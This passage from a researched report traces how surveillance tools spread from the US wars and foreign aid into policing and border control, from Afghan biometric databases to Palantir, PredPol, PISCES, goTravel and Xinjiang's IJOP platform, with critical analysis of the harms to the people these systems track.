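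US ambitions were larger in Afghanistan, where a guide for commanders called for fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of everyone living in an operational area, along with their address, work and tribe. The Pentagon's biometric database eventually held records on at least 2.5 million people there, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022). The Afghan government had a separate database, the Afghan Automated Biometric Identification System, which dated from 2009 and was modelled on the American one. It was meant to keep criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police. The FBI provided training, mentoring and help with sharing data.

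The United States funded the salaries of Afghan forces, and corrupt officials invented "ghost" soldiers to collect the pay. In March 2016 the US command supporting those forces hired Netlinks, an Afghan company, to build another database, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System. The contract required the system to connect to the biometric database so that every salary would go to a real person.

That connection never worked as planned. The US Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel and Pay System* (2019) found that clerks typed in each person's biometric number by hand and that nothing checked whether the number was genuine. The command had paid the contractor $26.2 million by then. Costs reached $64.8 million by June 2021, according to *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) by SIGAR, the US special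 inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. SIGAR still found no electronic link between the two systems. Of 175,195 personnel records, 7,100 (about 4%) had duplicate national identity numbers, and one gave an enlistment date in 2050. SIGAR also questioned $232 million in salary payments.

Both audits concerned fraud and payroll, and neither set out to examine what an enemy could do with the data. The system collected at least 40 items on each person, including information about relatives and the tribal elders who had vouched for them. Many of the details that made it harder to add fake soldiers to the payroll also made real soldiers easier to find.

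The United States also paid contractors to train Afghan intelligence analysts. US auditors reported in 2017 that they could not determine whether $457.7 million of such training at the defence and interior ministries had worked, because the Pentagon had not collected enough performance data.

### What the Taliban obtained

When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they took over the ministries, including their offices, staff lists and many of their computers. The evidence varies from one database to another.

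| System | Records | Evidence of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Biometrics, relatives, tribe, religion, profession | Probable: the Taliban control the issuing ministries |
| Pentagon biometric database | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Partial: captured scanners held local copies |
| Afghan biometric database | Soldiers, police, criminal suspects | Disputed: unknown to Human Rights Watch, "believed" transferred in a British review |
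| Army and police pay system | Estimates from 500,000 to over 700,000 people | Disputed: one account has the servers leaving the country |
| Intelligence service payroll | Staff of the former spy agency | Unverified: an unnamed former official said the Taliban had it |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges, relatives, addresses, cars | Circumstantial: judges describe searches that seem to draw on it |

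Accounts conflict most over the pay system. A staff member of the UN Development Programme told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had unrestricted access to every government system. A former government adviser gave the opposite account. Technology officers in both ministries and a senior employee of Netlinks had told the adviser that they lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the United States had removed the servers. Neither the US government nor Netlinks gave a substantive answer.

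Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of British defence intelligence, wrote the British review, *The Independent Policy Review* (2025), after the Ministry of Defence leaked data on about 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. He says that the Taliban obtained the old government's payroll, pension, medical and bank records for soldiers and police, and that they are "believed" to have obtained the biometric records too. His description of the biometric and pay databases relies partly on an August 2021 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, so it does not independently settle the dispute about the servers.

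American troops carried a handheld device called HIIDE, which photographed faces and scanned irises and fingerprints. Two US military officers told Human Rights Watch that each device could store several thousand profiles, including those of people who worked for US agencies. Most biometric data was kept on secure servers elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*. Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric data privacy could cost people's lives* notes that the Taliban may have had scanners long before 2021, since troops began using them in 2007 and could have lost some at any time after that.

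In 2016 and 2017, before the Taliban's 2021 takeover, Afghan journalists reported that Taliban fighters had stopped buses, scanned passengers' fingerprints and killed those they identified as members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* adds that nobody knows where the fighters got the data to match the scans against.

After the takeover, the Taliban's best-documented tool for finding former government staff was employment records. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban had used these records to identify people for arrest and execution. It documented 47 killings and disappearances of former security personnel in two and a half months. That same month, Taliban fighters held a former military commander for 12 days and scanned his fingerprints and irises with a HIIDE device. He said they threatened to kill him if the scan confirmed his service,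 but it found no match. This shows that the Taliban tried to use the scanners, but the missing match could mean that they lacked the main database, that his record was absent or that the device failed.

The judges' accounts are more ambiguous. One judge, who had worked on domestic violence cases, said Taliban members searched her mother's house on their first night in control of the city. She believed only the Supreme Court system held that address, but a neighbour or colleague could also have known it. Some Afghans had prepared for this danger years earlier by giving false information. Five of the six judges interviewed by Human Rights Watch had hidden their profession when they registered for an identity card, and a deputy commander had registered as a farmer.

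Rimmer found little evidence that the Taliban were running a campaign of retribution by 2025. He argued that the leaked British data was unlikely to put many people in greater danger, partly because the Taliban already had so much information and neighbours usually knew who had worked for the old government. The UN mission recorded at least 800 abuses against former officials and soldiers between August 2021 and June 2023. Killings continued after that, but observers could seldom establish the motive.

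Members of Parliament challenged this conclusion in April 2026 (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). One witness had told Rimmer of deliberate killings and of a Taliban unit that hunted Afghan special forces who had worked with Britain. Rimmer said he had looked for corroboration and found none, and that everyone else he had spoken to disagreed with the witness. Some MPs suggested that his finding had conveniently helped ministers to close an expensive resettlement scheme. He denied that anyone had steered him. His evidence is stronger on whether the Taliban ran an organised campaign in 2025 than on how they chose their victims in the first months of their rule, when most of the documented killings took place. Neither Rimmer nor Human Rights Watch identifies a killing after August 2021 that followed a confirmed biometric match.

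### From the wars to American police

While US forces were using Palantir abroad, the company was also selling its software to police in the United States. The Los Angeles Police Department began using it around 2009 to search arrest reports, licence plate scans and other records together. In 2011 the department started Operation LASER, which aimed to remove violent offenders from small areas. Analysts used Palantir to gather information on suspects and ranked them by points. They gave a person five points each for gang membership, a violent criminal history, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, and one point for each recent contact with the police.

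That last rule made the ranking reinforce itself, because a high rank led officers to seek a person out and each new stop added a point. A gang member on probation whom officers had stopped six times scored 16, while a gang member on parole with a handgun arrest and no recent stops scored 15. The hamlet ratings in Vietnam had a similar loop, in which a poor grade brought bombing that worsened the next grade. In March 2019 the police department's inspector general found that officers had chosen and tracked people inconsistently and that some people on the lists had little record of violent crime. The department ended the programme a month later.

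From 2012, Palantir gave New Orleans free use of its software. Analysts used it to map connections between people in police records and to identify those likely to shoot someone or be shot. Because Palantir donated the service, it did not go through the city's normal purchasing process, and city council members said they had not known about it. *The Verge*, a news site, revealed the arrangement in February 2018, and the city let it expire. As often happens in foreign aid, free supply removed the contract that would have alerted outsiders.

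PredPol, a product that forecast where crimes would happen, had a different military connection. Its founders included Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and George Mohler, a mathematician. The US Army Research Office helped to fund the research behind it. The model came from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock raises the chance of others nearby. A burglary similarly raises the risk for neighbouring houses, partly because burglars return to places they know. In its simplest form, the expected number of crimes in a small square on a given day is:

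expected crimes = m + the sum, over past crimes there, of (k × w × e^(−w × days since the crime))

Here m is the square's normal daily rate, k is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and w controls how quickly the effect fades. Suppose m is 0.02, k is 0.3 and w is 0.1. Three days after a single burglary, the expected daily number of crimes is 0.02 + 0.022, or about 0.042, roughly twice the normal rate. After 30 days it has fallen to about 0.0215. The program marked the highest-scoring squares, each 500 feet across, on a map for patrols.

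Members of the same research group fitted this type of model to reports of civilian deaths in Iraq, where one attack could also set off others. Police in Los Angeles began testing PredPol in 2011. In a later controlled trial there and in Kent, England, the model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did, and patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Several of the trial's researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. In 2019 the Los Angeles inspector general could not determine whether the product had reduced crime in ordinary use, and the department dropped it in 2020.

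### The boomerang thesis

The philosopher Michel Foucault argued in a 1976 lecture that European states had brought techniques of colonial rule back home, which he called a "boomerang effect". Later writers, including the historian Stuart Schrader in his work on the Office of Public Safety, have applied the idea to American policing. The clearest example from these wars is an anti-gang programme in Springfield, Massachusetts. Michael Cutone, a state trooper who had served in Iraq with the Army's Special Forces, helped to start it in 2009 and modelled it on counterinsurgency in the Iraqi town of Avghani.

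Palantir fits the thesis less well. The CIA helped fund the product before police used it, but Los Angeles adopted it at about the same time as many units in Afghanistan, so the police did not simply inherit a tool already tested in the war. PredPol's mathematics came from seismology, and its team developed the burglary model with Los Angeles crime records. The Army's funding links PredPol to the military, but it does not show that police received a method devised for the battlefield.

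Many methods and tools also passed from police to soldiers. One possible example is CompStat, the New York police's regular review of mapped crime figures. Military officers in both wars held similar reviews of mapped attacks, though the similarity alone does not prove that they copied CompStat. The evidence is firmer for Analyst's Notebook, a program that military analysts used widely to draw network charts. The British company i2 first sold it to police investigators. The Pentagon also hired former detectives and federal agents to work alongside combat units, and in 2010 Marines joined Los Angeles police on patrol to prepare for Afghanistan. Flynn and colleagues compare watching a house from the air to a police stakeout and describe searching documents and questioning detainees as law enforcement work.

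Transfers therefore went in both directions, often through the same companies and people. Residents of Los Angeles were far more able to challenge the software than Afghans were. In Los Angeles, an inspector general published an audit, and both the points system and PredPol ended within about a year. Afghanistan had no data protection law, and Afghans whose details went into the pay system had no comparable way to get them removed.

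## Police and border aid: intercepts, watchlists and passenger data since 2000

While US forces were building databases in Iraq and Afghanistan, US civilian agencies gave similar tools to foreign police and border services. In Latin America they worked mainly through drug enforcement, which Congress had exempted from section 660's limits on police aid. Privacy International's *Teach ’em to Phish* (2018), a survey of state support for surveillance abroad, lists State Department money for a wiretapping system in Uruguay, 13 interception sets for Venezuela's drug office and a project for an Argentine fusion centre on the US model. It also cites WOLA, a Washington research group, which counted 57 US security assistance programmes before September 2001 and more than 100 by 2017.

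### Wiretaps in Colombia and Mexico

An interception system copies the calls and messages of a chosen phone to a monitoring room. Its software usually also stores call records (who contacted whom, when, and through which mast) and charts the contacts. The chart includes everyone who called the chosen number, even though the court order may name only that number.

Colombia's prosecution service runs an interception system called Esperanza, which the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) supported. Investigators send the phone company an order, and the company passes on the calls. The Colombian police later bought a second system, PUMA, that copies traffic straight from the network. Privacy International described both in a 2015 investigation. Phone companies can see how many numbers the state taps through Esperanza and can question an order, but only the police know how many they tap through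 PUMA.

The scandal that followed centred on another body, the Department of Administrative Security (DAS), an intelligence agency that answered to President Álvaro Uribe. In February 2009 the magazine *Semana* revealed that DAS officers had illegally wiretapped and followed Supreme Court judges, journalists, opposition politicians and human rights workers. The court was investigating ties between Uribe's political allies and right-wing paramilitary groups. Some of the spying was simple, as when one officer recruited court staff who hid a recorder in the room where the judges met.

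In August 2011 *The Washington Post* reported, from Colombian prosecution files and interviews with former officers, that DAS units had received US money, training and interception equipment for work against traffickers and guerrillas, and had used them to spy on judges and Uribe's opponents. US officials said they had not known about the spying. There is strong evidence that Americans equipped and trained units that took part, but weaker evidence about which devices recorded which calls. No court found that US officials had ordered or approved the spying.

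The United States moved its aid from the DAS to the police in 2010. Uribe's successor closed the agency in 2011, and in 2015 the Supreme Court convicted María del Pilar Hurtado, a former director, over the wiretaps. Similar surveillance continued, and in 2020 *Semana* reported that army intelligence units had compiled files on more than 130 people, including American journalists, with details of their contacts and movements.

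In Mexico, the State Department paid Verint, a US and Israeli company, about $3 million for a monitoring centre under a contract from 2006 or 2007. According to Privacy International, its purpose was to "intercept, analyze and use intercepted information from all types of communications systems". The contract also included tracking mobile phones on a map. Genaro García Luna, Mexico's public security minister from 2006 to 2012, set up Plataforma México, a national platform that let police forces search one another's records. In 2023 a New York jury convicted him of taking bribes from the Sinaloa cartel. He was taking them while he controlled the shared records, but the case concerned drug trafficking and did not settle whether the cartel had used the platform.

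In another Mexican case, the DEA obtained identification numbers in 2011 that could be used to track the phones of Zetas cartel leaders, and shared them with a Mexican federal police unit whose officers it had vetted and trained. Someone in Mexico sold or gave the information to the cartel, which went looking for the informant. Gunmen killed dozens of people, possibly hundreds, in and around the town of Allende. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica traced the massacre to the leak. Training in how to use the equipment would not have prevented the leak or stopped the Colombian officers from misusing their access on behalf of the government.

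### Crime maps

The New York police's CompStat reviews spread abroad through consultants as well as aid. Each week, staff map recent crime reports, and senior officers question area commanders about the clusters. In 2002, businessmen including Carlos Slim agreed to pay former New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani's firm $4.3 million to advise Mexico City's police. One of the firm's 146 recommendations was a version of CompStat. The State Department later paid for CompStat training in Central America, including for Panama's national police.

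The method depends on people reporting crimes. Mexico's national victim survey regularly finds that more than nine in ten crimes never lead to an investigation file, so a weekly crime map there shows where people go to the police. The method also gives commanders a reason to record fewer crimes. Many retired New York commanders said in a survey that pressure over the figures had led officers to downgrade offences.

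Good evaluations are rare, and they test the patrols based on the maps more often than the meetings. In the largest, in Bogotá in 2016, Christopher Blattman and colleagues worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. After eight months the direct effects were modest, and property crime seemed to move to nearby streets. The results ruled out a fall in total crime of more than 2% to 3%. Homicides and rapes may have fallen by about 5% across the city, but this was less certain. Uruguay's interior ministry tried PredPol, the forecasting product that Los Angeles later dropped, and stopped using it after finding little advantage over its own crime statistics. The maps may help direct patrols to the most violent places, but the evidence does not support expecting the large falls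 in crime that consultants associated with New York.

### Four systems for screening travellers

Border software draws on records that airlines already hold. Advance passenger information (API) consists of the flight and details taken mainly from the passport, namely name, date of birth, nationality and document number. The passenger name record (PNR) is the booking, and can include a phone number, email address, payment details, the full itinerary and travelling companions. Officers can use API to check a person against a list, and PNR to find links between people.

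| System and supplier | Data that goes in | What flags a traveller | Who can see the result | States using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES, US State Department | Passport scans, face images, fingerprints | Watchlist match, suspect document, unusual travel pattern | Host country's border officers | 23 (2025) |
| ATS-Global, US Customs and Border Protection | API, PNR, some ship passenger and crew lists | Watchlist match or a rule that users write | Host agency, and the US where the two share data | Unclear |
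| BITMAP, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Fingerprints, photographs and personal details of people whom partner officers stop | Match in US databases | US agencies, which decide what to tell the partner | 14 (2018) |
| goTravel, United Nations | API and PNR | Watchlist match or a rule that users write | Host country's passenger information unit | 7 live |

PISCES (Personal Identification Secure Comparison and Evaluation System) is the oldest of the four. The State Department began it in 1997 under its Terrorist Interdiction Program, and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton developed much of its biometric component. An officer scans a traveller's passport and takes a photograph and fingerprints, and the system compares them with the lists. According to the State Department's *State Dept. Introduces Terrorist Interdiction Program* (2002), officials can also use it after an attack to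 look up who is trying to leave in a hurry. GAO counted nearly 150 ports of entry abroad using PISCES in fiscal year 2010.

The count of 23 states comes from Biometric Update's *Somalia’s biometric border overhaul signals deeper US engagement*, an account of the system's launch in Mogadishu in 2025. American officials trained the Somali officers over four days. In May 2024 the State Department signed a memorandum on PISCES with the Prosecutor-General's Office of Tajikistan. A Tajik court banned the country's main opposition party as a terrorist organisation in 2015, so a Tajik terrorist watchlist can include peaceful opponents of the government, and the software will match their passports as accurately as those of violent suspects.

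A PISCES system can also pass to a new government. Privacy International listed 16 recipient countries in 2018. Since then, soldiers have seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and the Taliban have taken Afghanistan. The new rulers took over whatever PISCES equipment was still at those countries' airports.

US Customs and Border Protection offers other countries a version of its own targeting system, called Automated Targeting System-Global (ATS-Global), with a free licence and help in connecting to airlines, according to its slide presentation *Automated Targeting System Global (ATS-G)*. The slides emphasise finding people unknown to any police force. One sample rule flags men aged 16 to 45 who hold a certain passport and whose previous trip out of the country was to certain places. Another replaces the passport criterion with a comparison between the apparent origin of the traveller's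 name and the country of travel. A man with a foreign-sounding name can therefore be flagged because of his family's background. Link analysis then connects him to anyone who shares his phone number or email address or who arrived at the same time.

The host government owns the data and decides on sharing, but the slides list exchanging traveller data, targeting rules and results as benefits of partnership. How much the United States sees therefore depends on each agreement. According to Security on Screen's *CBP reaches agreement with Paraguay to secure borders*, Paraguay's customs directorate signed a memorandum in April 2018 and later an agreement on data security. The hardware and some software came from the State Department's counterterrorism bureau and a Justice Department police training programme, so one installation involved three US departments. U.S. Customs and Border Protection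 also publishes the source code of a related program, GTAS, which the Maldives customs service adopted with help from the World Customs Organization. Any government can download GTAS and run it behind its own firewall, without an agreement or a licence file.

BITMAP (Biometric Identification Transnational Migration Alert Program) sends data from partner countries to the United States. Since 2011 US immigration officers have trained and equipped partner police, mostly in Latin America, to take fingerprints and photographs of migrants and others they consider suspicious. US agencies search for the person in criminal, immigration and military databases, and the record can help them recognise the same person at the US border years later. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill to put the programme into law, and supporters said it had identified hundreds of known or suspected terrorists.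 Such a match means only that the person resembles an entry on a US watchlist, and does not show that he or she has done anything wrong. Migrants fingerprinted by police in Panama may not know that the United States will keep their prints.

goTravel began as the Dutch government's Travel Information Portal. The Netherlands provided it to ten countries and then donated it to the UN, which offers it through its Countering Terrorist Travel Programme. Airlines send records to a national passenger information unit, and the program checks them in real time against national watchlists and Interpol databases and against rules that the unit writes. The UN cannot normally see the data, because each state runs its own copy, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *goTravel FAQ*. The program logs every search, demands a written reason for each watchlist entry and rule, and removes sensitive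 booking details such as meal choices. It doesn't use AI, though later versions might. Updates and support are free for two years, after which a state can stay on by paying between $50,000 and $350,000 a year, according to its income per person.

Seven states were live on goTravel, but the programme behind it is much larger. Six years after the programme's 2019 launch, the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's web page *Countering Terrorist Travel Programme* reported that 91 member states were working with it, 69 of which were receiving full assistance with laws, staffing, airline connections and software. The FAQ also describes plans to cover ship, rail and road passengers, connect to PISCES, and add a module that would let a government tell an airline whether to allow someone on board. With that module, a match could lead to a passenger being refused boarding before meeting an officer.

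According to the FAQ, 99% of passengers pass without manual checks. In a country with five million passengers a year, the remaining 1% would leave staff with 50,000 records to check. If 100 passengers were genuine suspects and the program flagged all of them, one in 500 of those records would belong to a suspect. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 16,667 hours a year, or about nine full-time analysts.

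### European aid and the Ombudsman

The European Union financed similar tools after the number of migrants reaching Europe rose sharply in 2015. That year it set up an Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, which eventually operated in 26 countries. The fund helped Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and others build civil registers and biometric databases, partly so that European governments could identify those countries' citizens and return them. Campaign groups said that during a crackdown on activists in Niger, the fund supplied drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a mobile mast to identify nearby phones.

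Between August and November 2019, Privacy International requested documents from 11 EU bodies to find out what checks the EU had made. These included the border agency Frontex, the police training agency CEPOL and several departments of the European Commission. *Complaint to the European Ombudsman under Article 228 TFEU*, which Privacy International and five other groups filed in October 2021, reports that every body that replied either seemed to hold no prior human rights assessment of its surveillance aid or refused to disclose one.

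The Commission's clearest reply concerned Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the EU had bought an interception system for the State Investigation and Protection Agency. The Commission said it had no risk or privacy assessment, because its contract covered only the purchase of equipment and the Bosnian authorities were responsible for using it lawfully. It told Privacy International that there was "no obligation or need" for a data protection assessment of the African databases. But it said that its projects reviewed each country's data protection law and helped governments draft better laws.

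The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined only the Africa fund in this case. Before the complaint, the Commission had told one of the groups that it could not make partner countries adopt European standards before receiving software, and had no mandate to monitor the tools after a project ended. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited staff review before approval and the threat of suspending funds.

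Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, rejected this defence in November 2022. Her staff reviewed 20 projects, and her *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact* found only three whose documents identified a concrete human rights risk and proposed a remedy. The risk sections mostly concerned logistics. Internal guidance said that one session of expert review should be enough, and the committee that approved projects could have as little as five working days to read the papers. Stopping payments has little effect on a government that already has a wiretapping centre, and O'Reilly said that suspending funds appeared possible only for some projects and not for transfers of technology or training.

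She did not rule on whether the EU should have supplied the equipment or investigate whether anyone had misused it. She suggested that future trust fund projects have a separate human rights assessment with measures to reduce the risks, but the Commission could ignore this. The suggestion would apply to few projects, because the Africa fund had stopped approving new ones at the end of 2021 and much of the EU's new aid came through a different budget programme, Global Europe.

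Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries* records that the Ombudsman opened two more inquiries in October 2022, into Frontex and the EU's diplomatic service. In November 2023 she called on the diplomatic service to strengthen transparency, accountability and attention to human rights in its civilian missions abroad. Access Now, one of the complainants, welcomed the decision. But in September 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that the Commission still had no adequate procedure for following up allegations of abuse in Africa fund projects. There is little public evidence that the Commission had made a separate assessment compulsory for surveillance aid by 2026.

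The EU suspended security cooperation with Niger within days of the July 2023 military coup, but it could not stop the use of equipment it had already delivered.

### Security Council duties and the argument over them

Donors can present free border systems as help with a legal obligation. In 2014, in response to the thousands of foreigners joining Islamic State, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2178, which required states to stop suspected fighters from crossing their territory. Resolution 2396, adopted in December 2017, obliged every member state to collect API, develop the ability to use PNR, build watchlists of known and suspected terrorists and collect biometric data. Resolution 2482 extended this approach to organised crime in 2019. Many states had neither the software nor the staff to comply.

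The donors had helped to create that obligation. According to Biometric Update, Nathan Sales, then the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, said the Council adopted Resolution 2396 "at the instigation and urging of the United States". Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, argues that western states with long-standing schemes pushed for global rules, which governments of every political type now apply. Papers, Please!'s *Surveillance as a service (SAAS)* (2025) calls the Council's orders illegal. That is a minority view, since resolutions of this kind bind UN members under the Charter, but the Council also told states to respect human rights law when carrying them out.

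The security argument doesn't depend on the resolutions. A fighter who flies home through three countries may appear suspicious only to someone who can see the whole trip, and a weak border in one country gives him a way into the others. Passenger records can also help investigators solve crimes. After a failed car bombing in Times Square in May 2010, investigators matched a phone number from the sale of the car to one in Faisal Shahzad's earlier border records. Officers then found his name on the passenger list of a flight about to leave for Dubai and arrested him on board. There is less evidence that the systems donors gave away have helped. The State Department said in 2002 that its programme had identified known or suspected terrorists, but it gave no numbers, and in the programme's early years it mainly counted installations and trained officers.

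European experience gives a better idea of the errors. EU states must screen passenger records under a 2016 law, and the EU's Court of Justice noted in June 2022 that at least five of every six people flagged by automated checks in 2018 and 2019 had been flagged wrongly, as staff found when they reviewed the cases. Up to one in six was therefore flagged correctly, which is far better than one suspect in 500, partly because the European checks cover many serious crimes and so look for many more people. The court upheld the law but restricted checks on flights within the EU, ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, and generally barred states from keeping records beyond six months on passengers who gave no grounds for suspicion.

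Those limits do not come with the software. goTravel lets each state set a retention period to suit its own law, and the EU is one of the programme's donors. In a country with no effective data protection authority, the program has the same log and audit functions, but perhaps nobody outside the police will ever read the log. The UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism (2023) accepted that coordinating passenger data is a proper task for international agencies, but objected to supplying the software to states without adequate safeguards.

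Donors and critics disagree more about who should bear the risk than about the technology. Donors assume that a recipient will mostly use a watchlist against people whom other governments would also call terrorists, and that bad entries can be corrected later. Critics reply that the recipient alone decides who goes on the list, and that a correction does little for a traveller who has already been detained or turned back. The UN has never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so the donors' assumption is hardest to defend in countries that treat opposition as a security threat. A donor could reduce the risk by refusing to supply such countries, requiring an independent body to read the logs, or keeping the right to withdraw updates. Such terms would fit naturally in the goTravel agreements and PISCES memoranda.

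## Police software in China: from American imports to Chinese exports

Donors gave away most of these border systems, but China's police bought their early analytic software, much of it from American companies. Chinese companies later developed their own products and sold them to police in dozens of countries, often financed by loans from Chinese banks.

### The Associated Press investigation

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, published the fullest account of the American sales in September 2025, after a three-year investigation. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that US companies "to a large degree designed and built" the surveillance state.

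Two leaks support the claim. The first consists of thousands of pages of classified plans and ledgers that a whistleblower took out of China. They came from Huadi, a state-owned military contractor that worked with IBM. The second contains more than 20,000 emails and a database from Landasoft, a Shanghai company that used to resell IBM software. Reporters also collected over 4,000 procurement notices and interviewed more than 100 people, according to *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025). Three outside specialists judged the Huadi papers authentic, and reporters checked the Landasoft material against public records.

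Most of the interviewees from China spoke anonymously, so readers cannot weigh each person's testimony. The AP's findings on Xinjiang, in China's far west, also overlap with older reporting. The journalist Yael Grauer, who obtained the Landasoft emails, had earlier obtained the Landasoft-built police database behind The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021).

### IBM, Huadi and the Golden Shield

China's Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield around 2000 to connect the records of police forces across the country. According to Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, the plan consisted of a national network to carry the records, platforms to merge them and command centres to analyse them. China imported a policing method as well as software. In 2003 the ministry began to adopt intelligence-led policing, a British approach from the 1990s that bases decisions about operations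 on analysis.

IBM worked with Huadi on the second phase. The 2009 blueprints describe databases for tracking hundreds of thousands of people online and include the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule". Huadi and IBM also worked on a national fingerprint database and a counterterrorism system for the military and China's secret police, the Ministry of State Security. Also in 2009, IBM, Oracle and the mapping company Esri sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of software for a police mapping system, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. Such systems alert officers when a blacklisted person leaves a province, county or even village. Esri denied involvement.

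The AP puts total American sales to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies in the billions of dollars, while the leaked ledger, which covers police purchases for the Golden Shield, records tens of millions. The blueprints are good evidence that IBM helped design the second phase, but Chinese police decided whom to track with it.

### i2 and its copy

IBM bought i2, which made the link analysis program Analyst's Notebook, in 2011, and licensed Landasoft to sell the software to Chinese police. Xinjiang was a promising market. Most of its Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live under close control, and riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, had killed nearly 200 people by the official count in July 2009. Engineers for the regional government told the AP that officials blamed unconnected databases for the failure to foresee the riots. The government then began to merge records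 from banks, railways and phone companies, and demanded information on suspects' relatives going back three generations. In an August 2009 pamphlet, IBM cited the riots and offered technology to prevent such problems.

Leaked emails show that IBM's agents sold i2 to police in Xinjiang during the 2010s. IBM says it has no record of any such sale to the region's Public Security Bureau, that it cut ties with its former partner Landasoft in 2014, and that it has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. By then Landasoft had its own platform, which one of its project managers wrote was "developed based on i2", and in autumn 2015 it signed contracts with the Xinjiang police. Landasoft had lost a supplier when the partnership ended, but it kept what its staff had learned from years of selling and adapting i2.

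IBM kept promoting i2 elsewhere in China. It held a conference on the product in Beijing in 2018, and a marketing presentation, apparently from the same year, lists the internet police of Shanghai and Guangzhou as users.

### How the Xinjiang platform chose people

After attacks in 2014, including a bombing at Urumqi's railway station hours after a visit by President Xi Jinping, the authorities expanded surveillance in Xinjiang. From late 2016, a mass detention campaign put around a million people in camps and prisons. The campaign's central software was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP).

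Sources disagree about who built the platform. Procurement notices name a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, and another of its subsidiaries made the phone app that officers used. The AP says Landasoft's software powered the platform. Both accounts could be right if Landasoft supplied one component, but no public document explains how the companies divided the work.

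Human Rights Watch hired a security company to reverse engineer a copy of the app. The company did not connect to the central system. The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones, along with records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and visits to petrol stations. Police also plugged phones into a scanner, which officers called the "anti-terrorism sword", and copied their contents. During home visits, officials added personal details, including height and blood type. The platform linked all this information to the person's national identity number, so entity resolution was much easier than in the Varga example, and most of the harm came from what the authorities chose to treat as suspicious.

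Much of the platform appeared to run on simple if-then rules. If the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the system prompted an officer to investigate. Other triggers included using more electricity than "normal", going abroad for too long and having a relative with a new phone number. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The officer questioned the person, filled in a form and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious. Officials then decided whom to detain, with no court involved.

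*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems from six countries, also argues that machine learning helped the Chinese system to collect data, especially by recognising faces, but that simple rules determined detentions. The campaign also relied on nearly 100,000 police officers recruited by the region and about 200,000 officials it sent to visit households.

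### The 100-point score

Neighbourhood committees in Urumqi also scored residents on paper. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Population Data Collection Forms* reproduces a form that the Uyghur poet Tahir Hamut Izgil brought out of the region in 2017. Each person started with 100 points and lost 10 for each of these facts:

- being Uyghur
- being aged 15 to 55
- being unemployed
- holding a passport
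- praying every day
- having religious knowledge
- having visited one of 26 listed countries
- having overstayed a visa or come home late
- having contacts abroad
- teaching children at home

A score of 80 or more meant "trustworthy", 50 to 70 "ordinary" and 40 or less "untrustworthy". People in the last group were at high risk of detention. IJOP also used the information from the forms. Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs’ Security Risk* describes a scoring sheet for 13 residents of one neighbourhood in July 2017. The first two rows below come from that sheet, and the other two are invented.

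| Resident | Points lost for | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur, aged 85 | Ethnicity, passport, daily prayer, religious knowledge, listed country | 50 | Ordinary |
| Uyghur, aged 29 | Ethnicity, age, unemployment | 70 | Ordinary |
| Uyghur, aged 30, employed, returned late from visiting a sister in Turkey | Ethnicity, age, passport, listed country, late return, contact abroad | 40 | Untrustworthy |
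| Non-Uyghur with the same history | Age, passport, listed country, late return, contact abroad | 50 | Ordinary |

In the invented cases, ethnicity alone moves a person into the group most likely to go to a camp. The Xinjiang government told the AP that its technology does not target any particular ethnicity, but the form contradicts this. No item on the form measures violence or plans for violence.

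None of the 13 residents on the sheet fell into the lowest category. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. According to a leaked police bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and jailed another 706. Those two groups made up 67% of the people flagged.

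### Who was flagged, and how officials checked

Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, whom IJOP had apparently flagged. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Other reasons for detention included studying the Quran, repeatedly switching off a phone and belonging to an "untrustworthy" generation born after 1980. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list, and about four in five of those were detained because of something a relative had done. The list records no accusation of violence against any of them.

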